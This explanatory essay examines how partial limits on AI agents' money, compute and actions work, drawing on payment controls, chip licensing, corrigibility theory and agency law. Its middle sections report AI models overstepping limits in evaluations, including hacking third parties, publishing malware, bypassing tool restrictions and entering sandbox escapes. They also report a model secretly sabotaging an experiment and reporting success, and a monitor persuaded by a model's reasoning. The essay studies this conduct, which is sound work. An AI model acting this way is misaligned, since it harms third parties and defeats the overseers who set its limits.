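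Circle's code can only block an address. Spark's *Programmable Compliance* explains that Tether's can also destroy the tokens at a blocked address, so one more command turns a freeze into something close to confiscation. Stablecoin Insider's *Can Stablecoins Be Frozen* reports that issuers have released only about 3.6% of blacklisted addresses, and that more than half of all frozen USDT was destroyed in 2025.

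In the US, the GENIUS Act will soon require licensed stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze tokens, even in the wallets of people they have no relationship with, according to Steptoe's *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*. Sullivan & Cromwell's *GENIUS Act Implementation* (2026) describes the detailed rules that the Treasury proposed in April 2026. No agency had issued a final rule by August, so Wüst (2026), in *Stablecoin Compliance Requirements Under the GENIUS Act*, expects the law to take effect on January 18, 2027.

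### Finer controls on an agent's payments

A company seldom wants to freeze its own agent's whole budget. It can instead combine several narrower controls:

- **A spending cap** limits each order, or the total for a day or month.
- **A list of approved payees** restricts payments to accounts that the company has checked.
- **A second signature** means that neither the agent nor the person who approves its payments can pay alone. A digital wallet can enforce this by requiring two separate keys.
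- **A signed mandate** is a record, signed by a person, of what the agent may buy, at what price and until when. The payment service compares each order with it.
- **A prepaid account** stops working when it is empty, so the agent cannot run up a debt.

These controls would treat the planted instruction to order 50 valves for $450 differently. The order is under the cap and goes to an approved supplier, so the first two controls would let it through. A mandate for "200 steel bolts, up to $450" would stop it if the payment service can read what the order is for. A mandate for any parts the factory needed that month would let it through. A second signature helps only if the signer is attentive, so a company should probably save second signatures for large or unusual payments to avoid approval fatigue.

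Banks have long offered caps, payee lists, double approval and prepaid accounts. Signed mandates for agents are newer, and Google published a protocol for them in 2025. Mastercard, Visa and Google already let agents buy things for users, according to IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*. Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the technology firm SHI, told IT Brew that people widen an agent's permissions to solve one problem and then forget to narrow them again. Mauriello thinks banks will have to make permissions expire automatically instead of leaving that to users.

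### The digital peculium

A budget can limit what the company owes as well as what the agent spends. In Roman law, an owner could give a slave a separate fund, the *peculium*, to do business with, and the owner's liability for that business was limited to the value of the fund. Leibo and colleagues propose a "digital peculium" for AI agents, which would be registered capital or insurance that covers the damage an agent may do. It would work much like money held in escrow.

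Suppose the company puts $10,000 into such a fund, and its agent wrongly cancels a custom order, which costs the manufacturer $25,000. The manufacturer can collect at most $10,000 and loses the other $15,000, because the company's other property is protected. A small fund therefore moves risk from the owner to strangers. Leibo and colleagues criticize other arrangements in which owners take the benefits and third parties bear the risk. A regulator could base the size of the fund or insurance on how much harm the agent could do.

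The agent also shouldn't be able to spend the money meant to cover its liabilities. If it had already paid out $9,800 for parts, the manufacturer would find only $200 in the account. A workable version would need two accounts, one for spending and one that only a successful claimant can draw on.

Copying is another problem for the digital peculium, which is still only a proposal. Leibo and colleagues warn that an agent under sanctions could clone itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of a "phoenix company" start a new firm to escape the old one's debts. The fund would have to cover claims against every copy, and someone would have to keep a register linking the copies.

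### Quotas and approval for computing power

Cloud providers already limit their customers' computing. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Access control by cloud providers gets the top rating because providers routinely suspend accounts, restrict how many processors a customer can have, and refuse to run certain models. They also record chip-hours for billing, so they can enforce a quota without looking at the customer's code or data. But a customer can move to another provider or split the work among several, and cloud providers can't impose these limits on a company that owns its processors.

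A provider can also require approval of each job before it runs. *WADJET* (2026) is a research design for authorizing whole jobs on one type of reprogrammable chip. The most ambitious version would let a large training run start only after several parties, possibly governments, had all signed it cryptographically. Ansari rates this as speculative because no prototype exists and nobody has settled what should happen when one signatory fails to respond.

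*Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes writing an agent's budget into a signed computing license with an expiry date. The chip would enforce a maximum that no license could exceed. The budget would have to be in units that hardware can count, such as operations or running time. Metering can prove how much computing a model used, but not whether the result was harmful.

### Chips that stop without a license

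Under offline licensing, a chip that somebody has already bought keeps working at full speed only while its owner can obtain new licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the steps:

1. A regulator signs a license that names one chip, carries a serial number and permits a set amount of work.
2. The chip checks the signature against a key in memory that the owner cannot alter. It rejects a license for another chip, or one older than the last it used.
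3. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip shuts down or slows until it receives a new license.

Suppose a chip runs at 1.5 billion cycles a second and its license covers 10¹⁵ cycles. The license lasts about 667,000 seconds, or just under eight days. If the regulator decides to stop the owner a day after issuing the license, the chip can still run for almost a week. A license for fewer cycles would shorten that delay, but the owner would have to renew more often.

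A quota on each chip also has the same weakness as a budget on each copy of an agent, because an owner with ten times as many chips gets ten times the computing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that licenses that set such quotas limit whole training runs, so whoever issues them would need to add up the computing allowed to each owner.

Intel's On Demand service similarly sells customers licenses to unlock certain functions of chips they already have. Licensing for AI chips is much less advanced. According to *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024), a minimal version could reach existing chips within a year through an update to their built-in software, if the chips have three fairly common security features. Ansari cites an estimate that licensing built into the hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop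 and four more years to come into wide use.

The locking circuits would take up little space. One design puts 10,000 small locks on a chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors, for a total of up to 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on Nvidia's H100. It would be harder to protect the locks from an owner who has physical access to the chip, and to persuade anyone to accept them. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) reports Nvidia's argument that there is no such thing as a good secret backdoor. Ansari expects many states to reject a system that lets a foreign government switch off their computers.

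American policy has so far moved toward locating chips rather than disabling them. Nvidia's location tool covers more than 100,000 processors, and on November 30, 2026 the company said it would require some foreign cloud providers to use it, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Chip Security Act would make location checks mandatory. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that in early December congressional leaders cleared the act for inclusion in the annual defense bill, which had not yet passed. The act would not allow anyone to turn off a smuggled chip, Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports. Bill Foster, a member of Congress, plans to propose that power next year. An earlier Foster plan, described in Reuters' *US lawmaker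 targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, would have kept improperly licensed chips from starting up.

| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Asset freeze by a government | In force |
| Blacklisting of stablecoin addresses | In use |
| Caps, payee lists, second signatures, prepaid accounts | In use |
| Signed mandates for agents | Protocol published |
| Cloud quotas and suspended accounts | In use |
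| Location checks on AI chips | In use for some chips, with a legal duty before Congress |
| Renewable licenses for AI chips | Proposed |
| Training runs that several governments must sign | Proposed, with no prototype |
| Digital peculium | Proposed |

### Buying a blocked power from somebody else

Money and computing power are useful for almost anything, so an agent that keeps them can often use them to get the result of an action it is barred from taking. Suppose the company bars its purchasing agent from using a data broker that sells people's home phone numbers. The agent needs to reach a supplier's manager about a late delivery and pays a freelance researcher $80 to find the number. The researcher buys it from the same broker for $50. The payment service records only a small payment to an approved freelance platform. The agent may not have been trying to evade the restriction, since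 hiring a researcher is a normal way to find something out.

If an agent is banned from buying a $50 service but can get the same result through an intermediary for $80, the ban has only raised the price. More generally, the agent can still get the result whenever some permitted payee will do the job and the price of the blocked service plus the intermediary's markup is within the agent's spending limit. An agent with enough computing power could also retrain a model to restore a missing ability, or sell processor time to pay for another model.

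Export controls on AI chips have met the same problem on a national scale. The US restricts sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies kept their money, and some used it to rent computing from foreign data centers with Nvidia chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that this route supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes another route, in which shell companies import chips legally into Malaysia or another third country, relabel them, ship them to China and disappear.

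A November 2026 US rule restricts both routes. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told ChinaTalk that closing some loopholes makes others more important. For example, the rule does not apply inside the US, so Chinese companies might rent from data centers near Washington instead of in Malaysia. The two-fifths estimate is still a reason to close the rental route, because replacing that much computing would probably take time and money.

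One remedy is to give the agent something harder to exchange than money. If the company gave it $400 of store credit with a bolt supplier, the agent could buy only what that supplier sells. It could no longer hire the researcher, but it also couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier. The restriction fails if the supplier will refund the credit in cash.

### Limits on actions and limits on effects

The company could forbid the effect (obtaining anyone's home phone number by any route) instead of the action (buying from the broker). Sanctions law does this. The terrorism regulations in the eCFR define a transfer as any act whose purpose, intent or effect is to change rights in property, directly or indirectly, and they separately prohibit transactions that evade the rules. They also block the property of any company in which blocked persons together own at least 50%, even if the company is on no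 list. This rule applies if three blocked persons own 20% each but not if they own 16% each, so even a ban on effects can have a threshold that people can stay just below.

Broad bans prohibit a lot of harmless activity. Without authorization, the same regulations forbid sending a blocked person even food or medicine to relieve suffering, and bar American lawyers and accountants from working for one. OFAC then has to permit some of this activity through licenses and exemptions.

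As an invented example, suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 payments a month. Of these, 60 go to freelancers and resellers, and two of those 60 are for phone numbers that came from the broker. Suppose also that a reviewer, human or AI, catches 90% of forbidden purchases and wrongly blocks 5% of lawful ones.

| Limit | Forbidden purchases stopped, on average | Lawful payments blocked |
|---|---|---|
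| Block the broker by name | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| Block all freelancers and resellers | 2 of 2 | 58 |
| Review every payment for its effect | 1.8 of 2 | About 50 |
| Review only payments to freelancers and resellers | 1.8 of 2 | About 3 |

The last option is the best compromise, though it misses any intermediary the company did not think to include in the category. It is also less certain than the $500 check, because somebody has to judge what a researcher's report contains.

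Limits on computing usually avoid that judgment by counting an input. The EU's AI Act, for example, imposes extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, using that count as a proxy for whether a model is powerful enough to be dangerous. Ansari lists ways to get such a model while staying under the threshold, such as training a small model to imitate a larger one. A lower threshold would catch more of these models, but also more harmless ones. Limits on how fast chips can exchange data also affect harmless work, because scientific simulations need fast connections too. Ansari found no analysis of what limit would prevent the largest AI training runs and still permit legitimate work.

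### How much title is worth under a broad limit

The $500 ceiling takes almost nothing from the company, which can lift it at any time. A freeze leaves an owner little except the chance of getting the property back, so the value of title depends mainly on how likely release is and what condition the property will be in by then. Frozen dollars in a bank earn interest, so if OFAC releases them after five years, the owner has lost the use of the money but little of its value. If a blacklisted stablecoin address had a 3.6% chance of release, title to $10,000 there would be worth about $360. This estimate is rough because the 3.6% is a share of addresses, not dollars, and issuers may still release some of the addresses that remain blacklisted.

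Processors lose value faster than money because newer ones keep outperforming them. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip whose license has expired falls to 1% of its normal performance. A company with 100 such chips would have the computing power of one but would still have to house them all. It would still own the chips, but title would have little practical value unless it could renew the licenses or sell the chips. American courts sometimes treat a limit this severe as a taking of property that requires compensation.

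The right to sell therefore makes a large difference to how much the owner loses. A driver with a suspended license can sell the car for its full price, because the restriction applies to the driver, not the car. If a chip license worked the same way, a restricted company could sell its processors to someone allowed to run them and lose relatively little. But it could then use the cash to rent computing elsewhere. The sanctions rules prevent this by also freezing the proceeds of a sale. Without a similar rule for computing, a limit that leaves the owner more value also leaves it more money for getting around the limit.

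## Whether trained systems keep to the limits they are given

An agent that keeps its budget and processors when its actions are limited could use them to get around the limit, so a lot depends on whether it tries. Suppose the purchasing agent must get a $600 pump to the factory by Friday, and the payment service refuses anything above $500. A program that searches for ways to reach a goal will find several, such as splitting the order in two, asking the supplier to bill part of the price later, or asking a manager for permission. If its only goal is to get the pump there on time, it will rank these options by how likely they are to work, and asking the manager may come last even if the agent isn't hostile to the company.

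Shutdown gives a goal-directed agent a similar reason to resist, since a stopped agent can't pursue its goal. But an agent that has been shut down can no longer resist, while a partially restricted agent keeps running with the same goal and most of its means, and runs into the limit again in later tasks. It also loses much less than it would from a shutdown. We should therefore expect fewer drastic attempts to prevent a partial restriction, and more small workarounds once it is in place.

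### Corrigibility and indifference

In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, even though its existing goals give it a reason not to. It should let them alter it or shut it down, and should not deceive or manipulate them. It should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and ensure that people can also correct any new systems it builds.

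They examined a proposal to make an agent indifferent to a shutdown button by compensating it in its own scoring of outcomes. If nobody presses the button, the agent scores outcomes by U_N, which rewards its normal work. If somebody does, it scores them by U_S + c, where U_S rewards shutting down and

c = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed].

If the agent expects 100 from normal work and 10 from shutting down, then c, the amount added to the value of shutting down, is 90. Both outcomes are then worth 100, so the agent gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues found that this indifference is not enough for corrigibility, because the agent has no reason to keep the button working and might build a helper that has no button.

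A partial restriction adds a further problem, because the agent may still gain by working around the limit after it is imposed. Suppose the agent expects a score of 100 with all its permissions and 70 under a new limit. A bonus of 30 would remove its reason to stop the company from imposing the limit. But the agent keeps the bonus whatever it does next, so a workaround that restores the lost permission would raise its score from 100 to 130. Shutdown avoids this problem because the agent's new goal, U_S, is to be off. With a partial limit, the designers would have to write a new goal that counts every workaround as a failure, which would require them to define a workaround.

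### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) models an agent that tries to benefit its principal but is unsure what the principal wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the principal decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the purchasing agent is considering an unusual order. It thinks there is a 60% chance that the order is worth $600 to the company and a 40% chance that it would cost the company $500. Ordering at once is worth 0.6 × $600 − 0.4 × $500 = $160 on average, and doing nothing is worth $0. If the agent asks a manager who knows the answer, the good order goes ahead and the bad one does not, which is worth 0.6 × $600 = $360. Asking gains $200. In general, if u is the value of the action to the principal,

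E[max(u, 0)] ≥ max(E[u], 0),

so an agent of this kind never loses by deferring.

The result depends on a manager who makes no mistakes, an agent with real doubts, and a question that costs nothing to ask. If the manager decides wrongly 10% of the time, asking is still worth $304. But if the agent is 95% sure that the order is good, ordering at once is worth $545 and asking the same manager is worth only about $510, so the agent orders without asking.

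Carey (2018), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showed that a programming error can produce the same outcome. If the designers leave the principal's true preferences out of the set the agent considers possible, the agent can become confident in the wrong ones and ignore a command to shut down. A related objection is that an agent that has learned all it can from its principal has no further reason to defer. Defenders reply that an agent that really knows what its principal wants needs no correcting, and that designers can keep the set of possible preferences wide. Carey thinks it safer for shutdown to depend on one small component that people can verify than on an agent's whole picture of human preferences. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) found that even when the principal is perfectly rational, if the agent can see things the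 principal can't, their best joint strategy sometimes has the agent avoid shutdown.

The argument is also weaker for standing limits than for live decisions. A manager who rejects the pump order today has probably considered it, but a $500 ceiling set last year is much weaker evidence of what the company wants now. An agent that reasons only about the company's benefit could conclude, perhaps correctly, that nobody meant the ceiling to stop this order.

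### Exercises that were open to the internet

Developers do not train commercial models to make the off-switch calculation, so how these models treat limits has to be observed. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), covered 141,006 runs and described three incidents, in six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and its September 9 report added a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven runs.

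The test environments were seriously flawed. In each run, the model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves breaking into a practice computer to find a hidden piece of text. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a misconfiguration it did. The prompt also did not specify which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards that come with released products. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the problem lies in the supply chain for evaluations, since one outside partner built all four exercises. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company has since asked its partners to state boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment.

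Proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the misconfiguration does not explain everything the models did. In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. In September, it withdrew its earlier claims about what the models had believed and faulted them for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and for recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task.

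Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Its written reasoning during the incident mostly described the internet as a simulation, and it clearly labeled only about 1% of the evidence as coming from real systems. When Anthropic later showed the same evidence piece by piece to separate copies of the model, they judged 79% of it to be real. Anthropic also paused the record at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might, but almost none did by the time it published the software. The off-switch game relies on doubt to make an agent defer, and Mythos 5's doubt shrank as it went further with its plan, without good evidence that the plan was safe.

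Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but treated the attack as authorized. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with extra information added:

| Information added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 went on to access the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access is not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
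| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

This is encouraging for anyone who sets limits, because a clear prohibition worked where a sign that the target was real did not. For Mythos 5, the position of the instruction also mattered. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when a reminder of the permitted scope was the last thing it had read, in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. A spending limit given at the start of a task that runs for hours may therefore have little effect on a model that would obey the same instruction just before paying.

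Giving a model a permitted way to quit also helped. An internal research model had begun looking for other targets after its assigned one went offline. When Anthropic replayed that moment with a command for ending a broken task without penalty, the model quit within four turns every time. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to quit, but the quit command did not work. It tried to quit seven more times during a run in which it also broke into a third party's machine.

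### How often the models acted harmfully in repeated runs

Seven runs are too few to establish a rate, and a single good outcome can mislead. The internal research model eventually recognized that it was attacking a real company and stopped, which Anthropic's July report described as a hopeful sign. When Anthropic later replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

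Anthropic also built simulated scenarios and ran its models through them from the start. One was an exercise that the model could solve only by going outside its stated scope. Anthropic ran it 150 times and counted severely harmful actions, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person. Another was a set of ordinary software tasks that the model could not finish without probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it ran in.

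| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two columns rank the models quite differently. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its sandbox in the software tasks but acted harmfully in a third of the security exercises, so keeping to one kind of limit is weak evidence that a model will keep to another.

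The absolute rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the program running the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behavior. In every harmful run, the model had also written, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about how they are being graded respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Even so, the models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in production.

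### Working around everyday limits

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October are less severe and involve limits closer to those a company would put on a purchasing agent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds. Claude ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that was supposed to require a token or a fee, and got around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. The real-world impact was minimal. According to a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), most of the cases were what Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

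In some of these cases, the model made a mistake or its instructions had a gap. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a run in which Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times because it expected another confirmation page. When the same model sent a false tip about a homicide to a police website, its instructions barred logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to list what is permitted and deny everything else would have covered that case.

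The fetching tool is a better example of models treating a restriction as an obstacle. Anthropic had limited some of these tools to block unwanted actions, but several models, including Opus 5 and Mythos 5, found another way to reach the pages. They could do this because they still had access to the web. Anthropic responded by changing its training and cutting off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

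A simulation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, July 2026) comes even closer to a partial restriction. It was set in a fictional AI laboratory whose research agent had objected to an experiment. The project lead told the agent that the decision was final and took away its permission to post in the discussion channel, but left it able to change the experiment's code. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro acted against the decision in 19 of 20 runs, 11 of them in secret. In one of these, it arranged for the experiment to have no effect and then reported success. Eleven other models from several companies overrode the decision openly in 80 of 220 runs and secretly in one.

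Lynch and colleagues were looking for scenarios that produce failures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its 20 runs that it might be in a test. The models were reacting mainly to the experiment rather than to the loss of a permission. But the project lead had removed the agent's least dangerous way of disagreeing and left it the most dangerous one. A company that narrows an agent's permissions during a dispute could easily do the same.

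### What training changed

Part of the problem probably comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. If a task is broken so that only cheating scores well, training teaches the model to treat rules as obstacles. In spring 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using for problems ranging from cheating to faulty setup. It also deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where cheating was possible. In a simulation based on the OpenAI incident, that model attacked an outside company in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

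Training can also reward a model for stopping. Anthropic has made ordinary tasks impossible by adding a legitimate barrier, then rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get past the barrier. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few such tasks and one without, and released the one without, partly because employees found it more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. A checkpoint from the middle of training averaged about 5.2 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better. The released Mythos 5 averaged 4.1, and a version trained from the same checkpoint with more of these tasks averaged 2.8. The comparison used only 12 scenarios, graded by a model, but it is direct evidence that developers can train a model to be more willing to stop.

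Making such training carry over to new situations is harder. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Teaching Claude Why* on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, using fictional dilemmas in which it could reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behavior in similar dilemmas lowered its rate of misbehavior only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the ethical reasons for the behavior, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a person facing a dilemma worked just as well with one twenty-eighth as much text.

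The advice conversations also improved the model's results on a broader set of automated audits, while training it simply to behave well in dilemmas like those in the test did not. A developer setting permission limits could therefore train an agent on thousands of refused payments, see perfect scores on such cases, and learn little about what the agent does when a website refuses it. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they were trained on beforehand. Examples of good behavior evidently do not determine which principle a model learns from them.

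Anthropic credits such methods with improving its models from Opus 4.5 onward. Its pre-release audits of two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, gave no warning of what they would do in the misconfigured exercises. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The evidence suggests that training can greatly reduce how often a model breaks the kinds of limits its developers have thought of, and that nobody can yet say how much it helps with other kinds.

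### How far a limit can rest on cooperation

An agent that runs into a limit 1,000 times a month and works around it 1% of the time would commit ten breaches a month. An auditor can sort these out if each is a $600 pump purchase split in two to stay under a spending limit, but even one breach is too many if it sends suppliers' bank details to a stranger.

A second check helps less if the agent's reasoning can influence it. An automated reviewer that catches 89% of breaches would miss about one in ten if its errors were independent of the agent's. In the Mythos 5 incident, the errors were strongly related. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't, because the monitor also accepted the argument that the internet was simulated. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less useful, since Lindsey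 reports that the newer Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

Models also differ in what they do after being blocked. Anthropic replayed the incidents with the classifier from its coding agent in place. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company once the classifier blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. A check on a model like Mythos 5 therefore has to cover similar actions as well as the obvious one.

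A company can therefore reasonably rely on the model's cooperation alone where a breach would do little harm and be easy to see and undo. For anything worse, it needs a check that works whatever the model does. For some limits, though, no check can recognize the forbidden effect. For example, an agent that may not buy a phone number from a broker could pay a freelancer for it instead. In such cases the company depends mostly on the agent, but it can at least state the limit as an instruction, repeat it just before the agent pays, and accept "no supplier would sell the pump for $500" as a finished job.

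## Limits that law places on persons, companies and owners

Courts and legislatures have long restricted what people and companies may do without taking their property. Like a company limiting its AI agent, they can't count on the restricted party to cooperate. They enforce these limits in three main ways. They can treat a forbidden act as legally void, punish whoever did it, or get others to refuse to deal with the restricted party, as banks do when they freeze an account. Whichever they choose, someone bears the loss from a breach, and much of this law grew out of arguments about who that should be.

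### A company acting outside its purposes

A company's founding documents may state what the company is for. Under the doctrine of ultra vires (Latin for "beyond the powers"), anything it did outside those purposes used to be void. The classic case is *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche*, which the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided in 1875. The company was formed to make railway carriages and equipment, but its directors bought the right to build a railway in Belgium and hired a contractor, Riche, to build it. When the company backed out, Riche sued and lost because the company had no power to build a railway. The company kept all its property, but even a unanimous vote of its shareholders could not have made the contract valid.

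Treating contracts outside a company's stated purposes as void limits the company without policing, but the loss can fall on an outsider who did nothing wrong. In *Re Jon Beauforte (London) Ltd* (1953), a company registered as a dressmaker had switched to making veneered panels without changing its stated purposes. When it failed, a firm that had supplied coke as fuel for its factory claimed payment. The English court rejected the claim because the supplier was presumed to know the stated purposes, which were on a public register, and the order had come on notepaper that described a panel business. Companies could also use the doctrine to escape contracts they regretted. It gave shareholders little protection either, because company lawyers drafted statements of purpose so broad that they excluded almost nothing.

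Legislatures therefore moved the loss away from outsiders who deal with a company that exceeds its powers. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, nobody can challenge a company's act on the ground that its constitution gave it no capacity to act. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a similar rule in section 124 of its General Corporation Law. The limit can still be enforced there in some ways. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the act, the company can sue the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can seek to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the company.

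In Hohfeld's terms, these statutes turned a disability into a duty. The company can now make the contract, though its directors may be held responsible for it. A firm that doesn't tell suppliers about its purchasing agent's $500 cap is in much the same position.

### Limited guardianship

A court that finds an adult unable to make certain decisions can appoint a guardian for those decisions alone. Florida's guardianship statute divides the rights that a judge may remove into two groups. A guardian can exercise the first group for the person, including the rights to make contracts, manage property and choose where to live. No one can exercise the second group for the person, which includes the rights to vote, marry and hold a driver's license. The judge has to choose the least restrictive arrangement that will work and leave the person every decision he or she can still make. This is close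 to least privilege, except that the person starts with every right and the court has to justify each one it removes.

A court that appoints a guardian for a woman with dementia might take away her right to sell her house but let her keep the right to decide who visits her there. She still owns the house, and the guardian manages it for her benefit and needs the court's approval to sell it. If she recovers, she can ask the court to restore her rights.

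The law enforces this limit mainly by treating the person's contracts as void. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, a person whose property is under guardianship for mental incapacity cannot take on contractual duties, though the person may have to pay a fair price for necessities such as food. This holds even if the other party had never heard of the guardianship, because the court proceedings count as public notice. So if the woman signs a contract to sell the house, the buyer cannot enforce it. Nobody punishes her, and a bank or property registry that knows of the order will refuse to act on her signature.

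Legislatures chose to protect outsiders who deal with companies, but here the law protects the restricted person, because that is the purpose of the restriction. An AI agent that places a foolish order doesn't need this protection, although its principal might want it. The case for treating the order as void would then have to rest on how easily the supplier could have discovered the limit.

### Ending an agent's authority

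A principal can usually end a human agent's authority at any time, even if doing so breaks a contract between them. Ending the authority doesn't affect the agent's own property. Between the two of them, the authority ends once the agent has notice, but a third party who doesn't know it has ended can often still hold the principal to what the agent does.

In *Summers v Solomon*, an English case from 1857, Solomon owned a jewelry shop and employed his nephew to manage it. The nephew regularly ordered stock from Summers, and Solomon paid. Then the nephew left the job, ordered more jewelry in Solomon's name and disappeared with it. The court made Solomon pay because he had led Summers to believe that the nephew could place orders and had never corrected that belief.

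An agent who has lost actual authority can still bind the principal if the principal has led others to believe that the agent is authorized. Lawyers call this apparent authority. According to the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), it lasts for as long as an outsider can reasonably believe that the agent is still authorized. The principal therefore enforces the restriction mainly by telling people about it. Suppliers who know about the restriction refuse the agent's orders, and any who accept one anyway generally cannot make the principal pay. An agent who knowingly keeps acting without authority is liable to the principal for the loss.

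Revoking a credential can take seconds or minutes to reach every service, but apparent authority can last for months if nobody tells the suppliers. If courts treat orders from software the same way, a company that cuts off its purchasing agent's payment credential at 3:00 could still have to pay for an order the agent emails at 3:05. Solomon needed to send a letter to each supplier, and a company whose agent has dealt with 400 suppliers would need to notify all of them, or at least publish a list of valid agents that suppliers know to check.

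### The European Commission's powers over models

A company can lose permission to offer a model while keeping its weights. Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties under the Act, or to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found. It may also ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission's AI Office can first open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

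The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models. Withdrawing a system means preventing it from becoming available further along the supply chain. Recalling it means getting it back from the organizations that use it, taking it out of service, or disabling it. A provider that runs its model only on its own servers could do the equivalent by switching off access. A provider that has published the weights could stop distributing them but couldn't retrieve the copies on other people's computers, so it is unclear what a recall would require of it.

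The power is only to "request", but a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company that takes in €10 billion a year could be fined up to €300 million. A company that takes in €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The Commission must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond before it imposes a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the amount.

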